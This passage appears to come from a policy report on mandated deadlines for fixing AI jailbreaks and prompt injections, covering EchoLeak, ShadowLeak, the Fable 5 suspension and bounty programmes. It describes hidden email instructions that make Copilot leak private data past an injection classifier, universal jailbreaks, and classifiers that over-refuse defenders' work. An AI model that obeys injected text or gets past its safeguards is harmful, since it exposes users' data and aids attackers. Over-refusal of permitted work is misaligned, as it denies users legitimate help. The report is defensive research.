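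Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe several related designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In the strictest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. That could suit a chatbot that directs customers to the right form, but not a research assistant, which has to read the results. The paper proposes choosing a pattern for each application, because a general-purpose agent can't have both strong guarantees and full freedom.

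Developers can build all of these limits without waiting for a better model. A missing limit can be an ordinary flaw in the product, in a specific part that someone can change.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented flaw of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails, files and chats. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. Copilot might later read it while working for the employee and send private information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, warns in *EchoLeak* that anything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history and the documents it had fetched.

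Copilot therefore had all three parts of Willison's trifecta. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses, including one that got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect prompt injections. Gruss, whose company did the research, said that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points in the chain and failed.

The dates come mainly from Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, and from copies of the CVE record:

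- **January 2025:** Aim finds the flaw, after about three months of studying Copilot, and reports it to Microsoft.
- **April:** Microsoft tries a first fix. It reserves the CVE number on 9 April.
- **May:** Microsoft finds further security problems around the flaw. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* dates the fixes on Microsoft's servers to this month.
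- **11 June:** Microsoft publishes the CVE record and Aim discloses its research.

Microsoft said that no customers were affected and none had to do anything. Gruss said a full fix took five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw. He attributed part of the delay to the problem being so new that Aim and Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain it to them. A deadline might have shortened that part. It would have helped less with the technical work, since the first attempt was incomplete and a rushed one might have missed even more.

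#### How EchoLeak would have fared under a deadline

Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record, includes the official ratings of the attack as automatable, with partial technical impact and no known exploitation. If Directive 26-04 had been in force, those ratings would have set a 14-day deadline for an exposed system. The deadline would have been three days if attackers had used the flaw and CISA had listed it.

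Neither deadline would have changed much, because only Microsoft could repair Copilot, and it had finished by the time an agency could read the CVE record. A deadline could have sped up the repair only if it bound Microsoft and started when Aim reported the flaw. Such a rule would be broader than one for exploited flaws, because nobody was known to be exploiting this flaw.

Customers could have mitigated EchoLeak if they had known they needed to. Aim Labs says that organisations could configure Copilot not to use emails from outside, which would have removed the untrusted source but made the assistant less useful. If criminals had been using EchoLeak in February, an authority could reasonably have ordered agencies to change that setting within three days, or Microsoft to change it for everyone, while Microsoft worked on the repair.

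#### What the repair left open

Microsoft said it had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was adding further layers of defence, but didn't specify the changes. The repair closed the route Aim had demonstrated from an incoming email to an outside address, but didn't give Copilot a separate channel for instructions. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'", and that a lasting fix would need either specific controls in each product or a new design.

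Similar flaws have continued to appear. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, records another command injection in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Its description matches EchoLeak's almost word for word. Microsoft calls the newer flaw "fully mitigated" and says nobody exploited it. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another case from the same year, which had also been mitigated by the time it was recorded.

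Neither entry gives the cause, so it isn't certain that a language model followed injected text in both cases. The entries do suggest that a vendor can block one attack route after another in the same product and still leave others open, as happens with ordinary software.

### How hard the repairs are

EchoLeak is one case in a closed product. Open-source software can be studied more systematically because anyone can read the patches. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) started with 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Only 41 needed a language model to take part in the attack. For comparison, they used another 75 that were ordinary flaws in software connected with language models.

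The correct patches were larger when a model was involved, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for ordinary flaws, although both kinds usually changed a single file. This is still a small job for an experienced programmer. Ma and colleagues found that all the changes were where the software uses the model's output, so programmers made them without altering the model.

They then tested whether automated tools could write the patches, combining five repair tools with four language models. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every test attack and left the software working. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws involving a model and about 36.6% of the ordinary ones. The best combination repaired 22 of the 41 flaws. The table breaks down that combination's results by what the vulnerable software does with the model's output.

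| What the software does with the model's output | Flaws | Repaired by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or a formula | 20 | 15 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Lets it choose tools or their settings | 7 | 2 |
| Displays it as formatted content | 4 | 1 |
| Parses it or passes it to other functions | 3 | 2 |

The averages are probably too low for the tools available at the end of 2026. One of the four models was GPT-4o, released in 2024, and without it the average for flaws involving a model rises to about 31%. The best combination also repaired nearly the same share of these flaws (54%) as of ordinary ones (56%), while other combinations showed a gap of 20 points or more. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 41 flaws, with as few as three in a category.

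The repair tools' most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left some version of the attack open. Other patches blocked the attack but broke something useful. For example, a program called LlamaIndex ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could make it create files. The repair tool wrote a filter for dangerous words, which also rejected harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. The developers' own patch made the database block the dangerous operation, however the query was worded.

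This shows, in a few lines of code, the difference between screening text and limiting actions. It also points to a risk of short deadlines, since a developer with three days left might accept an automated patch that stops only the published attack.

Every flaw in the study already had a developer's patch, so the study can't show what share of such flaws can be repaired. Ma and colleagues also didn't test whether a live model would produce the malicious output. They supplied fixed examples of it and checked what the software did with them.

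### Which flaws fit a software-style deadline

A tester could assume that the model has obeyed the attacker, give the product a fixed set of malicious model outputs, and check whether data leaves or a forbidden action happens. This method would suit an authority well because the result wouldn't depend on luck or on how the injection is worded, as it does when testing a jailbreak. Ordinary code that blocks an action will normally block it every time.

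Deadlines work best for flaws in software that people install. The existing limits could cover the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw and flaws like the 41 in Ma and colleagues' study. An update that removes the named flaw from the program is a fix and not only a mitigation, even though the model may still follow injected instructions.

Product-level flaws in hosted assistants, such as EchoLeak, fit nearly as well if the deadline binds whoever can change the product. That is often the developer, but if a company has built its own assistant and connected it to too many databases, it is the company, and a new model from the developer may not help. With two deadlines, as suggested above for jailbreaks, the first could require the responsible party to remove a permission, block a way for data to leave or disconnect the untrusted source, and the second could require it to restore the lost feature safely.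 The entry would have to name the attack route, for example from external email to outside addresses, because an order to make Copilot immune to prompt injection could never be marked complete.

A deadline doesn't suit the model's general tendency to obey injected text, because no update will guarantee a rate of zero. Sol's 3.77% may fall further, but an attacker who can reach millions of mailboxes can succeed even at a tiny rate. It would make more sense to set a maximum rate for each new release and use product limits to contain the attacks that still succeed.

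Browser agents are the hardest products to classify. They read untrusted pages, use private accounts and send information out, and removing any of these abilities takes away much of the reason for having one. A developer can still meet a deadline for a particular technique by adding a confirmation step for the action it abuses, or by making the agent work logged out on the affected sites. If neither stops an attack that criminals are using, the developer can comply only by switching the feature off until something does.

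## How fast developers respond now

No public dataset records how long developers take to fix jailbreaks. Figures like Verizon's 43-day median for software are possible because each flaw in the KEV catalogue has a number and a listing date, and scanners can detect which machines still have it. For jailbreaks, the public record is a few cases that companies, researchers or journalists have described. Most lack either the date the developer learned of the technique or the date it stopped working.

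The best-documented case is the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. It also seems to be the only case in which a government has set a deadline, which was 90 minutes.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

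Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week. They found a prompting method that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) reported that the date of first contact was unclear. If the researchers used the released model, Anthropic had at most three days' notice before the government acted.

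The government heard about the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

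An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The spokesperson did not say whether officials had requested the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

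Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while CISA's shortest deadline for a software flaw is three days, 48 times as long. No developer could train and check a classifier in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models.

#### Who refused what

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes Sacks as saying the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

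A source close to Anthropic disputes this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. An administration official said Amodei was unavailable at first, but the source said Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

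These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic clearly did not withdraw the model when officials first asked. The accounts differ on whether anyone had asked for a repair in terms the company could act on. Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although by then it had read a report it believed was the basis for the order. A written entry naming the product and the behaviour, like the ones CISA publishes for software, would at least have made clear what Anthropic was supposed to repair.

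It is also unclear whether anybody was exploiting the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having used it, but could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. CISA adds a software flaw to its KEV catalogue only on reliable evidence of exploitation, so a suspicion like this would not have been enough.

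#### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, at least eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings after Anthropic shared them with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found.

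Administration officials thought it was much worse. Fox Business reported that the workaround unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities. The National Security Agency had also concluded that users could get past the safeguards, according to 张's Chinese news report *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the administration's, and the administration has not published a test of its own. But Anthropic compared other models with what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a skilled attacker might have obtained more by using the technique on harder targets. Officials told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, so they may have been worried about what the jailbreak could lead to.

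According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's finding doesn't necessarily contradict the National Security Agency, because strong safeguards can still have a gap.

#### Building the classifier and agreeing on it

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. At a meeting on Monday they said again that officials were exaggerating the danger, and by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. 张 reports that on Thursday 18 June officials were still telling journalists that Anthropic had to solve the problem instead of arguing about how serious it was.

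By that afternoon the government had conceded that no model can be completely jailbreak-proof, according to *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End*, which relays Politico's reporting. The two sides had begun developing a shared way to grade jailbreaks, which became the severity scale described earlier. They therefore seem to have spent most of the first six days discussing whether there was anything serious to fix and what would count as fixing it.

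On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so this step probably depended more on who the users were than on the new classifier. CAISI tested and approved Fable 5's new safeguards before the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to the Miami Herald. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

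Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready. The "two weeks" in most accounts is the length of its joint work with the government, which included reviewing Amazon's findings, training, testing and negotiation. The work on the classifier took at most 18 days if Anthropic began training on the day of the order, or at most 12, including time for CAISI's tests, if it began only when the talks softened. The engineering alone may have taken much less time.

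Part of the delay had little to do with the technique. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in exchange for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for later models, and report malicious activity to the government. A developer might need weeks to negotiate terms like these, even if its engineers finished the fix in an afternoon.

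#### What the classifier cost

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a few of the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Outsiders have little to check this against. Earlier that month, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

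Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks, so those refusals can't be weighed against the classifier's benefit. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, reports that within days users were complaining about tighter restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. The biology refusals may have had another cause, since the classifier was aimed at one cybersecurity technique.

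Anthropic said it would spend the following weeks training the classifier to distinguish misuse from legitimate work. By 1 July it had stopped the technique, but only by also blocking more of its customers' ordinary work.

### What developers promise

After the suspension, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to apply preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak.

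This promise is narrower than it sounds. The deadline is counted from when Anthropic confirms a jailbreak's severity, not from when someone reports it, and in June the argument over severity took at least several days. Anthropic also promises only to begin a mitigation, and doesn't say when it will finish. The promise would not have covered Amazon's finding, which Anthropic considered minor.

Anthropic requires that it keep customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks after they happen. This less conspicuous change may do more to speed up responses, because investigators can search the data when a report arrives late, though only for a technique that somebody has used in the past month. Anthropic says the requirement has real drawbacks with customers.

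Anthropic has separate rules for software flaws that Claude finds in other people's products. These rules generally don't cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. Those reports come under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which is about the security of its systems and user data and predates Fable 5 by more than a year.

No other large developer appears to have promised to mitigate a jailbreak within a stated number of days. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote Google as saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

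The government is poorly placed to hold anyone to a promise. CAISI and the National Security Agency both said in June that they lacked the staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model on the market, according to 张. Officials instead wanted Anthropic to keep testing all its frontier models, find the jailbreaks itself and report them, which would let the company decide when its deadline for a fix started to run.

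### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

A developer has to receive a jailbreak report before it can respond, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to submit one.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run bug bounties that pay people for finding flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already resolved. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is unclear whether either agreement allows a participant who finds a technique that works on both companies' models to tell the other company.

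There is a good reason for these agreements, since people can use a jailbreak as soon as it is published. But coordinated disclosure of software flaws usually involves an embargo of a few months, after which the researcher can publish, so the developer has a reason to finish the fix before then. An agreement with no end date gives the developer no such reason, and it also hides how long the fix took.

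Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than its programme for biological weapons. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. It doesn't pay, although Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell jailbreaks to criminals. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the openness to government pressure after the suspension, since nothing about the risk itself would explain why the biological weapons programme is more restrictive.

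Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the technique that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. Google warns on its form for reporting unlawful content that it may take no action.

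SpaceXAI directs people to an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company might have fixed the problem without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing more can't know whether it is safe to publish or whether to report it again.

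Silence may be partly deliberate. Legal scholars have warned that a developer's record of a risk could help someone sue it for negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unacknowledged. They have no direct evidence that this motive explains any particular case, and outsiders could not easily distinguish deliberate silence from understaffing.

The reporter can also cause delay. Anthropic's public bug bounty rewards only reports with steps detailed enough for the company to reproduce the problem. This is reasonable, because engineers can't train a classifier against a technique they can't reproduce. But a usable report can arrive days or weeks after the first message, and a developer could extend that gap by repeatedly requesting more detail.

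#### Gleave and Barton-Cooper's proposals

Developers choose their own timetables and, in Gleave and Barton-Cooper's experience, don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. The pair's short-term proposals would make this easier to see. Developers would accept reports all year and for all kinds of serious harm. They would publish the rubric they use to grade reports, ideally allow appeals to an independent expert, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also routinely share jailbreaks and mitigations with one another and disclose how much they share.

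In the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this. It would check who was submitting a jailbreak, grade it by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo that allowed reasonable time for a fix, it would help the researcher publish. It would also pay the researcher a bounty funded by the developers, and publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the fixes took.

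Gleave runs an organisation that tests models and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, so both would benefit from better reporting channels. They say a clearinghouse could give regulators an institutional basis for mandatory deadlines, which seems right, because it would record the date of each report independently of the developer. They don't say how many days an embargo should last.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. CERT/CC can contact several developers at once but can't make them reply, as its 2025 notes on two systemic jailbreaks showed.

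### How long old jailbreaks keep working

Another way to measure developers' speed is to retry a jailbreak that has been public for some time. This requires no cooperation from the developer and detects unannounced fixes as well as announced ones.

The best-known retest is *Dark LLMs* (2025), by Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. They built a universal jailbreak on an idea published online more than seven months earlier, and many of the leading models they tried were still vulnerable to it. Several developers did not respond to their report, and others said their bounty programmes did not cover jailbreaks.

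The seven months are a lower limit for the models that failed. They don't show how quickly developers fixed the models that passed, which might have happened within a day. Fire and colleagues had also extended the published idea, so a developer could have blocked the original wording and still failed the test. Their result therefore measures how long a technique keeps working more than how long a particular prompt does.

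By the summer of 2026, how fast jailbreaks were fixed depended heavily on the developer, since the mostly public techniques in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests still broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the better-defended models remained vulnerable to new techniques. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks by the start of August, within weeks of the model's general release. When a finder keeps such a technique secret, attackers can't copy it, but outsiders can't retest it to see whether the developer has dealt with it.

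The slow cases can't all be due to technical difficulty. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence could adapt after somebody noticed a new jailbreak. A language model wrote many variations on one example of each jailbreaking strategy, and the researchers trained a classifier to block them. Their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. For a strategy that had worked half the time, this would mean about one success in 500 attempts.

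Attacks that differed more from the examples were harder to stop, and their success rate fell about 15-fold. At the same starting rate, the attacker would still succeed about once in 30 attempts. The models in the experiment are now old, and attackers could not study the new classifier and adapt to it. It was also a laboratory benchmark, so nobody had to agree on severity, answer to a government or keep paying customers happy. The experiment suggests that a developer with an example can quickly build a good first block, but it can't show how quickly a company will decide to use one.

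### Slow and refused repairs for prompt injection

Response times are better documented for prompt injection, because security companies often find these flaws and publish a timeline. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. OpenAI was faster with ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's research agent. The security company Radware reported it on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it about seven weeks later, in early August. OpenAI did not tell Radware that it considered the matter resolved until 3 September, so counting to that date would overstate the time to fix by about a month.

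Developers sometimes reply quickly that they will not act on a report. On 18 September 2025 the security company FireTail reported an injection technique that worked on Google's Gemini. Google declined to treat it as a security flaw, saying an attacker could use it only for social engineering. OpenAI also calls injection a form of social engineering, but responds by building defences against it.

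In Fable 5's first week, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safeguards. Within days, Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not got past its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Neither side fully disclosed the technical details at the time. Anthropic may well have been right, but response time means little in a case like this, because the developer can close the case by deciding there was nothing to fix.

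### The known cases

The table lists the cases with the most useful dates. "Time" runs from when the developer learned of the problem, where that is known.

| Case | Developer learned of it | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | January 2025 | First fix in April, further fixes in May | About five months, by the finder's account |
| Technique in *Dark LLMs* (several developers) | Public since 2024 | Many models still vulnerable in 2025 | More than seven months for those models |
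| Two systemic jailbreaks (several developers) | March and April 2025 | Some changed their services, but CERT/CC does not say which | Unknown |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | 18 June 2025 | Fixed in early August | About seven weeks |
| Spying campaign using a jailbroken Claude (Anthropic) | September 2025 | Banned accounts during a ten-day investigation | Up to ten days, for the bans alone |
| Injection technique in Gemini (Google) | 18 September 2025 | Declined to treat it as a security flaw | No fix planned |
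| Universal jailbreak (xAI) | October 2025 | Automated reply | No other answer by August 2026 |
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Between 9 and 11 June 2026 | Withdrew the model on 12 June, had a new classifier by 30 June | One to three days for withdrawal, at most three weeks for the classifier |
| Public claim against Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Denied that it was a bypass | Answered within days |
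| Gap in a classifier (Anthropic) | Unnoticed for eleven months | Disclosed in August 2026 | Eleven months before discovery |

The table includes the last case, although it was not a reported jailbreak, because the other times begin only when somebody notices a problem. Anthropic disclosed the case in its second risk report, and it led the company to revise its assessment of the danger from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). If an attacker had found the gap in its first month, even an instant response once the gap was noticed would have come ten months too late.

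An average of these times would be meaningless because they measure different things, from banning accounts to redesigning part of a product, and because only EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have reasonably clear dates for both the report and the repair. Both are prompt injection flaws in products. For jailbreaks, the only firm interval is the time Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 under a government order.

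The cases are also far from a random sample. Some became public because the flaw was spectacular, others because the researcher was dissatisfied or the government intervened. Routine successes rarely appear. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how developers attack their own models and pay outsiders to do so. Developers patch the flaws this uncovers, but most of those fixes are never made public, and the researchers involved have often signed agreements not to discuss them. When FAR.AI's testers reworded well-known prompts, they assumed that developers had already quietly blocked many of the originals.

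The worst failures may be missing from the table too. Someone who reports a dangerous jailbreak and gets no answer can't responsibly publish it, and may have no other way to attract attention. Barton-Cooper's unanswered report became known because he works in the field and wrote about it. It is therefore hard to tell whether the table makes developers look slower or faster than they are. A fair sample would require registering every report on arrival, before anyone knew how the developer would respond.

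## The arguments for and against a mandated deadline

The few cases with usable dates can't show whether developers in general are slow, so the argument for a compulsory deadline has to rest partly on developers' incentives. It depends on four claims:

1. Left to themselves, developers deal too slowly with jailbreaks that people are exploiting.
2. An adequate remedy is available in the time a deadline would allow.
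3. An authority can order somebody to apply the remedy.
4. The order would prevent more harm than it caused.

Each of the four claims may be true of only some jailbreaks and developers, and a deadline makes sense only where all four are true.

### Whether developers are too slow

Gleave and Barton-Cooper support the first claim most clearly. They think developers have a commercial reason to play jailbreaks down, because companies like to boast that their models have withstood outside testing. Lawsuits could counter that incentive, but in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to restrict developers' liability for mass harm. The company backed away from the bill after a public outcry. Anthropic had lobbied against it from the start.

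Other organisations distrust voluntary action more generally. FAR.AI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others argued in a September letter to the Senate's leaders that voluntary transparency will keep falling short unless Congress adds binding federal standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). It doesn't discuss jailbreaks, and its signatories could still prefer general standards to deadlines for particular flaws.

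The best evidence against the first claim is that Anthropic and OpenAI have built strong safeguards without any deadline. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They hope that publishing the comparison will encourage competition. It may, but public grading has had limited effect so far. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has graded developers' safety practices since 2024, and in its summer 2026 index it still gave Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D− for risk assessment. The grades are only a loose guide, since Google DeepMind got the same C+ as OpenAI and Anthropic although Gemini 3.1 Pro was far easier to jailbreak than their models.

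The first claim is therefore most plausible for developers with weak safeguards. This is a problem for supporters of deadlines, because blocking a single listed jailbreak achieves least at those companies.

### Whether a remedy can come in time

Google expects fixes to take long-term work and would dispute the second claim, which Gleave and Barton-Cooper would defend. Who is right depends largely on what the developer has already built. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed a layered defence that July, so both can respond to a new jailbreak by improving a system they already run, while a developer without one has to build it first.

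The methods for defending against jailbreaks are public. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, as well as screening requests and answers. But the strongest safeguards took more than a year to develop, so a two-week deadline might be fair to Anthropic but impossible for a new competitor to meet. The competitor could then comply only by withdrawing its product, so the order would in effect be a ban, though that might be the right result for a dangerous model that its developer can't defend.

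A developer could also meet a deadline but do little good, by blocking the listed prompt and not the technique behind it. Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about severity scores, arguing that simple scores in software security led organisations to focus on compliance and neglect the actual risks. The retests with unseen rewordings described earlier would deal with much of this problem.

The effect on engineers' time is harder to avoid. If each listed jailbreak takes a team two weeks to fix and the authority lists two a month, the team has almost no time left for improvements that would stop jailbreaks nobody has reported yet. The developer could fix several jailbreaks in one round of retraining if their deadlines fell on the same day. The authority could also keep the list very short.

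### Whether anyone can carry out the order

The third claim is easy to defend for hosted models, because the developer can change the model or switch it off. Open-weight models are the main obstacle, because the developer can't recall or update downloaded copies. Users can also remove the safety training, for example by "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. Many attackers don't need to remove it. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, said in December 2025 that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

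Open models are also only four to eight months behind closed ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which says the gap has narrowed over two years. Lawfare gives the example of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the gap stays the same, help that a developer blocks in a hosted model today may be available from an open-weight model within a year.

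An authority could still require the many companies that run open-weight models as a service for paying customers to put a classifier in front of the model. It could also order download sites to remove the files, and require the developer to test its next version before release, while the developer can still change it. None of these orders would affect a copy on a criminal's own computer, and the developer or the download site may be in a country that ignores them.

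### Whether the order would do more good than harm

Jailbreaks are already causing some harm. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking so that models will help them with weapons and attack plans. They also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A deadline would prevent only part of this harm, and it has drawbacks.

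#### Attackers who switch

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can reword it or try another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race. Blocked attackers will probably go from model to model until they give up, draw enough attention to get caught, or find one they can jailbreak.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an account of what attackers have been using. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and says AI has made them faster and cheaper. The agency attributes this largely to freely available hacking software, originally meant for security testing, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

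This partly supports the objection. The NCSC doesn't say how many of these attackers had first tried a well-guarded model, and they may have chosen the cheap ones for their price. The resellers' sales of illicit access to models that other companies run also suggest that some attackers still want hosted models. A deadline could affect those customers. Banning one account hardly matters to a reseller with many, but a new classifier checks requests to the model from every account.

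The NCSC also says that the tools give attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. For attacks like these, blocking a jailbreak in one hosted model will make very little difference. A deadline helps more when the best hosted models can do something that open ones can't yet, because an attacker who switches to an open model will get worse help, at least until the open models catch up.

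#### Defenders who are refused

Anthropic acknowledges that cybersecurity is a particularly hard area for safeguards because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Its replacement classifier for Fable 5 had trouble telling them apart, and a shorter deadline would give a developer even less time to find such mistakes.

Defenders already complain about this. Resilient Cyber's author was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when a classifier interrupted and moved the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8. Timm and colleagues had a similar problem when they wanted models to rate how harmful their test requests were. They used open-weight models because closed ones often refused.

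An independent researcher can switch to an open-weight model as easily as a criminal can, but a security team at a bank may be limited to the products its employer has approved. Over-blocking may therefore hinder some defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at. The timing would also be bad. Martin reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's account, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

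An authority could reduce this drawback while keeping the deadline. For the first few days, it could accept account bans or limits on a feature. Developers could also give vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish both how well their safeguards perform and how often they block harmless prompts. The recommendation is about biology but would work equally well here.

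#### Listings that spread the technique

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want much more disclosure than developers now allow, but even they think it is unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the affected developers have blocked it.

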